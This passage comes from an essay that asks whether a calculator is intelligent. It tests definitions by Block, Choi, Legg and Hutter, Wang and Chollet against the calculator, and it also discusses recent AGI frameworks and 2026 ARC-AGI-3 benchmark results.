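6. Therefore a thing can behave intelligently throughout a conversation without being intelligent.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise. Someone who believes that only behaviour matters could deny it and call the machine intelligent. But the printed table of sums makes the premise hard to deny, because the table can't add, and storing more answers in it doesn't seem to change that. Block's machine took a great deal of intelligence to make, as did the rabbit mould.

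The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. That allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but if just ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations.

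Whether this answers Block depends on what the test is for. If passing is meant to define intelligence, Block's machine is a counterexample even if it could never exist, because the definition would count it as intelligent. If passing is only evidence of intelligence, the impossibility matters, because a judge who meets a machine that converses well for an hour can be sure that it isn't using a table of every conversation. It must be producing at least some of its answers in another way, but that isn't yet good evidence that it is intelligent.

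Choi also objects that Block's machine couldn't answer questions that combine subjects in ways nobody had stored. That would be true of any real table, but Block's machine stores every conversation that fits into the test, including those that combine subjects.

### Counting answers against the length of the instructions

If a table and a rule can give the same answers, anyone who wants to tell them apart has to look inside. Choi proposes a way of doing this with numbers. He calls his measure intelligence density:

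density = log₂ *N* ÷ *C*

*N* is the number of independent outputs a system can give to different inputs. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe another more briefly. *C* is the length, in bits, of the program and data needed to specify the system, excluding working memory such as scratch paper. The measure is high when a short set of instructions can produce many different answers.

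Choi's main example is multiplication. A table for single digits has 100 entries, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, and each takes about 7 bits, so *C* is 700. The logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so the density is roughly 0.01. The multiplication rule that children learn needs the same table plus about 100 bits of instructions for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, so its *C* is 800. But those 800 bits are enough for numbers of any length. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so the density is 6.6*n* ÷ 800.

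| Digits in each number | Bits in the table | Density of the table | Bits in the rule | Density of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0.0095 | 800 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.00019 | 800 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 7,000,000 | 0.0000028 | 800 | 0.025 |

The table is slightly better for single digits, where a rule for carrying is a waste of space. After that it falls behind very quickly. (Choi prints 0.00005 for the two-digit table, but his own figures give 0.00019. He also allows only 7 bits per entry, though a product like 99 × 99 = 9,801 needs 14. Neither slip affects the argument.)

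Choi cares more about the trend in density than its value at any one problem size. A system "knows" a domain, such as multiplication, if the number of independent outputs keeps growing as the problems get bigger while *C* stays the same. It merely memorizes if it needs more storage for every new answer. This fits the common intuition that a child who can multiply any two numbers knows something that a child who has memorized a longer table does not. Choi also counts chess programs, language models and human brains as knowing their domains. He accepts that a brain has a far lower density than a tiny multiplication program at any given problem size, as a consequence of being able to do so much else.

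### Why an adding circuit "computes" but doesn't "know"

Choi places a calculator's adding circuit between a rule and a table of answers, and says that it computes sums without knowing addition. The circuit stores no answers, but an adder built for a fixed number of columns needs another full adder for each column it gains. Suppose that describing one full adder and its wiring takes 50 bits. A four-column circuit then takes 200 bits and handles 256 pairs of numbers, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so its density is 8/200, or 0.04. An eight-column circuit takes 400 bits and handles 65,536 pairs, whose logarithm is 16, so its density is also 0.04. The density stays the same as columns are added, neither falling towards zero, as the table's does, nor rising.

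An addition algorithm is a set of instructions: add the digits in this column and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, move one column left, and stop when there are no more digits. The instructions are the same length for four columns as for four million. The number of sums they solve per instruction therefore keeps growing as columns are added, so whatever follows them knows addition.

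Computer scientists already distinguish between a single program that handles inputs of every size and a family of circuits with a different member for each size. Applying this distinction to calculators gives odd results. Some calculators have a separate circuit for every column, while others reuse one small circuit for each digit in turn. Both kinds stop at eight digits if that is all the display can show, and their owners could use them for years without noticing a difference. But Choi doesn't count working memory, so a calculator that reuses one circuit seems to know addition and only lack the memory for longer numbers, while one with separate circuits computes without knowing addition.

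The verdict also depends on how someone describes the circuit. Choi counts gates, so doubling the columns roughly doubles the description. But the columns are identical, so "connect a million full adders in a row" describes them in far less space than a list would. Counted that way, *C* hardly grows, and the wide adder counts as knowing addition after all. Choi can't easily switch to the shortest possible description, because the shortest description of a big multiplication table is the multiplication rule, and the table would then count as knowing multiplication too.

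### Inputs, outputs and a machine that copies

Choi defines *N* as a number of outputs, but he doesn't always count it that way. For a logic gate with two inputs, he counts the two possible outputs, 0 and 1, rather than the four possible input combinations. For the adder and the multiplication rule, he counts pairs of inputs. The number of input pairs can be very different from the number of outputs. There are 100 pairs of single digits but only 37 different products, because different pairs can have the same product, as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 do. The ten thousand trillion pairs that an eight-digit calculator can add have only about 200 million different sums.

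Correcting the mistake changes Choi's figures but not his classification. For addition, counting sums instead of pairs roughly halves the logarithm, which roughly halves the density of both the circuit and the algorithm. The algorithm's density still rises without limit, and the circuit's still levels off. For multiplication of long numbers, the correction is proportionally tiny.

A device that prints whatever digits someone types into it causes more trouble for Choi's definition. Its instructions are short: copy this digit, move to the next, stop at the end. It can copy messages of any length, and one typical message doesn't help predict another, so its outputs are independent. *N* therefore grows without limit while *C* stays fixed, and by Choi's definition the device knows its domain. If its instructions take 100 bits, its density for ten-digit messages is 0.33, about four times that of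 the multiplication rule for ten-digit numbers.

Choi can't exclude the copier for giving wrong answers, because it makes no mistakes and his definition of density doesn't mention correctness. An adding program that never carried would also do well under that definition, and he would call it a powerful but poorly calibrated system. He could say that the copier knows copying and nothing else, since he measures every system relative to some domain. But the copier seems to fit his own description of a false positive for his theory, which is a system whose density grows without limit and that "no one would call intelligent".

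A natural fix would be to give no credit for information that was already in the input. The copier would then get nothing, because everything it prints was typed in. But addition would get almost nothing either, because a short fixed program can add any two numbers it is given, however long they are. To rank adding above copying, Choi would need to measure what a system does to its input, and comparing the number of outputs with the length of the instructions doesn't do that.

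## Intelligence as generality

Choi measures how a system handles increasingly large problems of one kind. But people who deny that a calculator is intelligent usually object that it can only do sums. For them, intelligence depends on generality, the breadth of tasks or environments in which a system does well.

René Descartes made this complaint in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He granted that a machine might do some things as well as people, or better. But he called reason "a universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He thought that nobody could in practice fit enough arrangements into one machine for it to handle every situation in life. He therefore concluded that a machine that beat people at one task but failed at others was working by its arrangement of parts and not by understanding.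 He reasoned the same way about animals, whose few impressive skills reminded him of clockwork, so he would have denied that either the cat or the calculator is intelligent.

A calculator fits Descartes' description of a machine well, since its chain of adders is a special arrangement for sums. A phone fits it less well, because its circuits stay the same when it switches from playing chess to translating Finnish. Descartes could reply that each program is also a special arrangement, but programs are much easier to add than gears, so his claim about what machines can do in practice looks much weaker than it did in 1637. His idea that intelligence is a matter of breadth has held up better, though he gave no way to measure it.

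### A formula for breadth

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is whatever is acting, and an environment is any problem it faces, from noughts and crosses to life in a city. A year later Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, developed the idea at length around this formula:

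Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

- *π* (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so each environment sets its own task by what it rewards.
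- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, including ones with an element of chance, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
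- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The rewards work as they do in animal training. Nobody can explain to a cat what a test is for, but the cat can learn which behaviour brings food.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should expect simple explanations to be right. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but its fifth value is 58. On an IQ test, 58 would be wrong, though the formula fits the first four numbers just as well.

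This made-up example has only three environments. Real environments would need much longer programs. The calculator gets every sum right and earns nothing elsewhere. The other agent is a mediocre learner that collects half the available reward in each environment.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Calculator's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the button that pays | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
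| Continue a pattern | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer sums | 8 | 0.0039 | 1 | 0.5 |

The calculator's score is 1 × 0.0039, or 0.0039. The learner's score is half the sum of the three weights, or 0.080. By this measure, the learner is about twenty times as intelligent as the calculator, even though it gets half marks in arithmetic.

Legg and Hutter reach a similar verdict on Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say its universal intelligence would be very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among an infinite number. They rank it below a very basic learner, which records what reward followed each action and repeats the most rewarding action nine times out of ten. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

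However, the formula gives a score but sets no threshold for counting as intelligent, and even a brick would score above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. By this measure, a calculator has a tiny amount of intelligence, which fits ordinary usage less well than saying it has none. It is less certain how well people would score. Legg and Hutter admit that much of the human brain deals specifically with information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score higher.

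The measure also has the weakness that Block found in behavioural tests, since it considers only what an agent does. Legg and Hutter accept this. They would give a high score to an absurdly large lookup table that did well across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for setting and marking sums, the program for the arithmetic environment is very short. Suppose it takes 1 bit in such a language, and the other two environments take 5 and 8 bits. The weights are then 0.5, 0.03125 and 0.0039. The calculator scores 0.5, and the learner, which earns half the reward in each environment, scores 0.27.

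The calculator is now nearly twice as intelligent as the learner, though neither has changed. It is the more intelligent of the two whenever arithmetic has more weight than all the other environments combined.

Switching reference machines can greatly change a program's weight, because the weight doubles with each bit removed from the program. Shortening the arithmetic program from 8 bits to 1, for example, makes its weight 128 times as large. Mathematicians often don't worry about the choice of machine, because switching from one to another changes any program's length by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number is small only relative to long programs.

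Hutter himself helped to prove that the problem is general. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which uses a slightly different version of the measure, starts with any agent whose behaviour a program could produce. It then describes an environment that behaves normally as long as its occupant does exactly what that agent would do, but gives no further reward after the first departure. This environment gets most of the weight on a reference machine where its program is very short, so other agents lose nearly all the available reward as soon as they act differently. The favoured agent can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paper points out that this works even for an agent that does nothing. It also works for a calculator, since a calculator follows a simple program. Conversely, a theoretical agent that gets the top score on one machine can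 score almost zero on another.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Others have looked for a mathematically natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to rank machines by how easily they could imitate one another and found that no stable ranking exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can imitate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. This test might also fail to exclude a machine rigged to favour calculators, because in Leike and Hutter's construction the program that imitates a rigged machine has to include the favoured agent's rule, and a calculator's rule is short.

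A better defence of the calculator's low score is that only a very peculiar machine would overturn it. Ordinary programming languages have built-in addition, but a program that sets sums must also choose the numbers, check the answer and give the reward. A program that rewards the agent whenever it presses 1 can skip most of this. On any machine that wasn't chosen to favour the calculator, many environments will be simpler than arithmetic, and the calculator will fail nearly all of them. The choice of machine matters much more when comparing two agents that are both fairly broad, such as a person and a language model.

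Legg and Hutter now seem to use the formula more as a guide than as a measuring device. Both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* says that its use of the score is "not literal" and suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could keep only tasks of current or future human interest. This would remove a vast number of pointless environments and probably raise the calculator's score, because people care about arithmetic. It would also make the measure depend on human interests, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid.

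### Where recent definitions put the calculator

Other recent definitions use human abilities as the standard instead of performance across all possible environments. Most of them define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the mental tasks people can.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is measured against people who have the relevant skill, and its levels run from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. The calculator is at Level 0, below "Emerging", and is classed as "Narrow Non-AI" along with compilers, which translate programs into instructions that a computer can run.

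"Narrow" plainly fits a calculator, but "Non-AI" is harder to explain. The table puts the chess program Stockfish at its highest level, "Superhuman Narrow AI", along with AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. A calculator also does one narrow kind of task better than any human, so by the table's measure of performance it belongs at the same level. Morris and colleagues can't easily use how a calculator works as a reason to exclude it, because their first principle is to judge systems by their capabilities, not their processes.

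"Levels of AGI" may simply have followed common usage in placing the calculator at Level 0, which is reasonable under Carnap's requirement of similarity. But then the placement comes from an earlier decision about what counts as AI, and neither performance nor generality explains that decision. Level 0 also includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small tasks for pay. That placement is easier to understand because the intelligence belongs to the people doing the tasks. The same explanation doesn't apply to a calculator, which does the arithmetic itself.

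In a February 2026 comment article in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (not the Chen who applied Carnap's list) and three colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They required both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They contrasted this with "narrow" intelligences, such as a calculator or a chess program. On their wording, a calculator has a narrow kind of intelligence, while Morris and colleagues don't even count it as AI, although both groups agree about what it can do.

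The philosopher Edward Feser objected to this use of the word. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three criticisms of the *Nature* definition:

1. It is circular. The article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, but "cognitive" often just means "requiring intelligence".
2. It is too broad. Feser thinks that calculators and chess programs only mimic intelligence, and a definition that can't tell mimicry from the real thing is like defining gold as a yellow metal. A miner with a lump of pyrite could use it to prove that he was rich.
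3. It confuses intelligence with its effects. People can do mathematics and science because they are intelligent, and an infant or someone with brain damage may be unable to do either. For Feser, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

The charge of circularity is fair, but a list of tasks would answer it. The second criticism is less convincing for calculators than for chatbots. Pyrite looks like gold but fails a chemist's test, whereas a calculator's answer to 7 + 5 really is 12. Feser needs to show that getting the answer this way involves no intelligence, and to do that he has to rely on his own account of what intelligence is. Chen and colleagues could also decline to look for an essence. They call their definition informal, and Carnap would have asked whether it was satisfactory for their purpose.

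Infants are a more serious problem, because a newborn does well at almost nothing. A definition that counts only present abilities therefore puts her close to the calculator. Someone who defines intelligence as breadth probably has to count what a baby could learn to do, which makes learning part of the definition.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give the kind of list that would answer the charge of circularity. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and they score systems from 0% to 100%. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from test results. A calculator would earn some credit for arithmetic and perhaps for speed, and almost nothing for the rest. Unlike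 the table of levels, this scheme doesn't need a separate category for things that aren't AI, because a calculator gets a low score by the same rules as everything else.

The list still depends on someone's choice of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the table of levels, says existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and proposes another list. A percentage score depends on which abilities are listed and how many marks each one carries, much as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on which environments have short programs on the chosen reference machine.

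### Are people general?

All these definitions assume that people are a good example of breadth. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject this assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what human survival required, such as moving around and planning, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see the abilities they lack.

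Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. An ordinary computer with the right program beats him easily, so they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards and that humans are bad at it. By the same reasoning, people are terrible at arithmetic, because even a very cheap calculator outperforms them.

Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that definitions of AGI fail on either of two meanings of "general." If it means able to do what people can do, the definition is inconsistent, because human abilities are only a small part of what is possible. If it means able to do everything computable, no system with limited resources could qualify. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. They add that a system that spreads its effort over everything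 will tend to lose to one that concentrates on a few things, so they see no reason for an AI that predicts protein structures to fold laundry as well.

The first half of the dilemma is mostly about the word "general", which doesn't have to mean "covering everything", just as a general store doesn't sell everything. The second half is weaker against Legg and Hutter than it looks, because they had already answered the "No Free Lunch" objection in 2007 by pointing out that their formula doesn't count every problem equally. Limited resources mean that no real system will get a perfect score, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it.

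Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a different objection, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis said that they were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

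Programmable calculators pose another difficulty for Hassabis's standard. With unlimited memory and the right program, such a calculator could also compute anything computable. If that were enough for generality, it would be as general as a brain. Hassabis would presumably answer that a brain can learn what to do, while someone else has to write the calculator's program. That is a good answer, but it distinguishes the two by their ability to learn rather than by their range.

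Goldfeder and colleagues also emphasize learning. They want researchers to aim for systems that can adapt to outdo people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system picks up new skills. A calculator picks up none, so their defence of specialists doesn't support calling it intelligent. It does weaken the argument that a calculator is too narrow to be intelligent, because if people are specialists too, being much narrower than a person doesn't by itself prove that a calculator has no intelligence.

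### How much breadth is enough

In his work on Carnap's requirements, Chen warns that a definition may be inexact if it relies on words such as "broad", because people can interpret them as they like. Counting tasks is also difficult. A calculator can add ten thousand trillion different pairs of numbers, which could count as ten thousand trillion tasks or as one. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, all those sums can count as a single environment because one short program can set them, but the measure depends on which reference machine is chosen. Anyone who instead uses a list of human abilities has to decide whether adding and dividing are two abilities or parts of one.

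No one seems to have a principled way to draw the line between narrow and general intelligence. Morris and colleagues leave open what proportion of tasks a general system should master. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes graded levels of generality, with more steps between narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied the tasks are.

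The lack of an agreed threshold for generality hardly matters for the calculator, which would fall short of any threshold. It matters a lot for the phone, which with enough apps could pass any test that counted only skills. Whether many unconnected skills add up to one mind is a separate question. The threshold has also mattered for language models. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as only "Emerging" AGI. By 2026, Eddy Keming Chen's group thought that year's models had enough breadth, while Genewein and colleagues considered current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

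Human breadth is a sensible standard for judging whether a machine could do people's jobs, but a poor one for intelligence in general. A cat falls far below it, yet cats ranked above every artificial system in the survey by Højer and colleagues. An adult who never went to school might fall short of the standard Hendrycks and colleagues base on a well-educated adult, but nobody should conclude that she lacks intelligence.

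A test of generality has to include some problems for which neither evolution nor a designer prepared the thing being tested. A calculator can't even begin those problems. Testing each thing only on the range of problems it normally faces would be fairer to the cat, which finds food, avoids dogs and gets home. But the calculator would then do better than the cat, because it faces only sums and gets them all right.

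## Intelligence as adaptation and learning

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to cope with situations nobody prepared a system for. More precisely, it is an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge when it has no procedure that is sure to solve its problem. It has insufficient resources when such a procedure, even if it had one, would need more time or memory than it has.

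Wang spells this out as three conditions:

- Finite. The system has limited speed and memory, and has to manage them rather than just use them up.
- Real-time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, including while the system is busy, and a late answer may be worthless.
- Open. Nothing restricts what the tasks are about, as long as they come in a form the system can take in. It has to do something reasonable even when a task is beyond its present skills or new evidence contradicts what it believes.

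A doctor in an emergency department meets all three. Her attention is limited, patients keep arriving, and any of them could have something she has never seen.

A calculator has limits too, but it doesn't adapt to them. It runs the same steps at the same speed however soon the answer is needed. It has a complete procedure for every calculation that fits on its display, and its keys can't be used to enter any other kind of problem. Wang calls this computation, in which a predetermined procedure leads from a given input to its output.

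The calculator doesn't adapt either, since it does its millionth sum exactly as it did its first. Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a single system, within its lifetime, uses past experience to predict the future. An attempt to do this counts as adaptation even if it fails. A driver who has learned the quickest way to work has adapted, although the route will make her late on the day the road closes.

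Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which in an animal would be an instinct. He says a fixed procedure is simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one in a stable environment, and that neither helps in a chaotic one. Arithmetic is an extremely stable environment, so on this view we should expect a machine to do it best without intelligence.

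A drawback of defining intelligence as adaptation is that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for being intelligent. The definition could include a system that kept adjusting to its experience but got nearly everything wrong, and it would exclude a calculator that was always right.

### Skill divided by preparation

The AI researcher François Chollet gives success a place in his definition, but he divides it by the preparation behind it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In a readable form, each task contributes:

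value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range. The terms mean the following:

- Value is how much people care about the task.
- Skill is how well the system ends up doing it.
- Priors are the share of the solution that was already in the system at the start. If the shortest program that does the task well is 1,000 bits long, and someone who had the untrained system could write that program with only 250 more bits, the priors are 0.75.
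- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, measured against the length of the same program. A slow learner who needs to hear something twice has it counted twice.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when someone has both the untrained system and the simplest program that gets the training examples right. It is high when the test differs a lot from the training.

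These made-up figures compare two pupils who learn to add with a calculator, giving the task a value of 1:

| | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pupil | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Slow pupil | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| Calculator | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculator is the most skilled of the three, but it scores zero under Chollet's formula. It leaves the factory with the whole solution, so its priors are 1 and it has none of the solution left to find. Legg and Hutter's formula gave it a tiny amount of intelligence.

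Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by preparation because enough preparation can produce any level of skill. He imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and responds to any new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the program could play superbly but would hardly generalize at all.

The definition may still be too narrow. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. If it is only one manifestation, a calculator that scores zero on it might still have some other kind of intelligence, though anyone who claims this would have to say what that kind is.

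### Whose intelligence is it?

In Chollet's account, a calculator's skill comes from the engineer who designed it. When an engineer works out how to solve an IQ question and writes the solution as a program, he writes, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

He uses the same idea to explain the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and that takes a general ability to learn. A chess program's makers may have done all the learning for it. People who stop being impressed by the program needn't be changing their standard, because they admired the ability to learn rather than skill at chess.

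The comparison to ink and paper fits a printed table of sums better than it fits a calculator, because ink doesn't do anything. An adding circuit computes answers that its designers never worked out. Still, the designers found the method and the circuit only follows it, which is probably enough for Chollet's argument.

The argument that a built-in ability belongs to whatever built it is harder still to defend with animals. A young spider can spin a working web without lessons because evolution, in a loose sense, designed it to. According to the theory of Core Knowledge, which Chollet adopts, people are also born with a few basic assumptions about objects, agents and space, and with a sense of small numbers that lets them add and subtract. By this argument, a baby's first arithmetic would belong to evolution.

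Chollet partly accepts this. His formula treats innate knowledge as priors, so a system gets less credit for a skill it partly inherited. But people also inherit ways of learning, such as expecting events to have causes, and he doesn't subtract these because he thinks they are intelligence. Evolution therefore gets credit for what people know at birth but not for their ability to learn, although it produced both.

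So the origin of an ability can't decide whose intelligence it is. If it did, nobody would be intelligent, and if a machine learned as well as a person, its intelligence would all belong to its programmers. It would be just as odd to count something as intelligent because it had no designer. If lightning struck a scrapheap and happened to assemble a working calculator, there would be no engineer to credit, but nobody would conclude that this calculator was intelligent and the ones in shops were not.

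It is unclear whether evolution itself counts as intelligent. Wang excludes it because its variations arise without regard to experience and survive or die out afterwards. Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, defines an intelligent system as one that generates possible solutions and judges them against a goal, and argues that natural selection fits this definition. If Wang is right, no intelligence produced the spider's skill, so a skill doesn't need an intelligent source.

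This objection does not apply to Chollet's formula, which does not refer to designers. The calculator rates lower under the formula because it started with a finished method for adding and had no way of finding methods for anything else. Its designers were certainly intelligent, but that does not rule out the calculator being intelligent too.

### From below 1% to 100%

No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program for a task, so nobody can apply Chollet's formula directly. He instead published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only Core Knowledge, so years of schooling or training shouldn't help.

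Training still helped, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and practise on them until little is left to adapt to. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this had probably happened, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

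The foundation launched a different kind of test, called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Players have a handful of controls, and no one tells them the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The developers ran programs that made up to a million random moves, to check that luck alone couldn't win any level after the first.

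The score depends on how many moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game, compared with people. It is therefore a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense, and players who try everything until something works score lower. People could solve all the games, but in March the best AI systems scored below 1%.

Part of the problem was memory. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and used software to condense the older parts of long games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and plan with it.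 Anthropic's Claude models then scored about 99% on the public games, although Zeng and colleagues had replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

ARC Prize now reports scores under two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and software condenses long histories. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

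| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model tested | Below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it treats every company's model alike, and because a truly general AI should be able to manage with it. That makes it better for ranking models. The adapted set-up seems fairer for testing whether a model can adapt at all, since the people who played these games could remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

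In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games.

This doesn't prove that the model is more intelligent than a person by Chollet's definition, because his formula also divides by priors, which a move count doesn't measure. In 2019 he wrote that nobody should use such a test to rate a system with more built-in knowledge than people are born with. A language model's training text is vast and presumably includes plenty about video games. The human players also had years of experience, so neither side started from Core Knowledge alone. The models can clearly work out unfamiliar games from very little play, but how efficiently they do so, counting all their preparation, is still unknown.

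### Learning that doesn't last

Most of these models retain nothing from the games afterwards, because playing usually doesn't change their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents tried short sequences of moves and kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out, along with reusable scripts.

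Torres Montoya argued in 2018 that a neural network stops being intelligent once its training ends, because from then on it only turns inputs into outputs. That description fits a network that labels one photograph after another, but it fits less well for an agent that uses its own notes to decide what to try next.

An agent's notes on a strange game help it win, though a sceptic could say they are only more input to a fixed program. A user can also change a calculator's later answers by storing 40 in its memory, but the stored 40 doesn't help the calculator with any new kind of problem. Something stays fixed in every learner, including people, who don't choose new rules for how their brain cells form connections.

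Some people can't keep what they learn either. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still follow a conversation and did well on intelligence tests. Over several days he also got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember trying it before.

Any definition that classified him as unintelligent would be a bad one. Wang's definition doesn't exclude him, because it requires a system to adapt during its lifetime but doesn't specify how long the changes must last. Chollet's formula doesn't exclude him either, because Chollet resets the system before each task to keep the mathematics simple, so a system isn't penalized for forgetting a task afterwards. It would be inconsistent to accept him but exclude a language model just because its learning ends with the conversation.

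The reverse case is someone who remembers everything but has stopped learning, such as an accountant who has filled in the same kind of tax return for thirty years. Wang could say that she still has the capacity to adapt and would use it if the tax laws changed. But that reply isn't available if she has become too set in her ways to adapt. Torres Montoya would accept that she does her returns without intelligence, since he thinks a well-practised skill no longer needs it. Most people would still call her an intelligent accountant. Cases like this are why *Defining Artificial Intelligence* argues that Wang should give success more weight.

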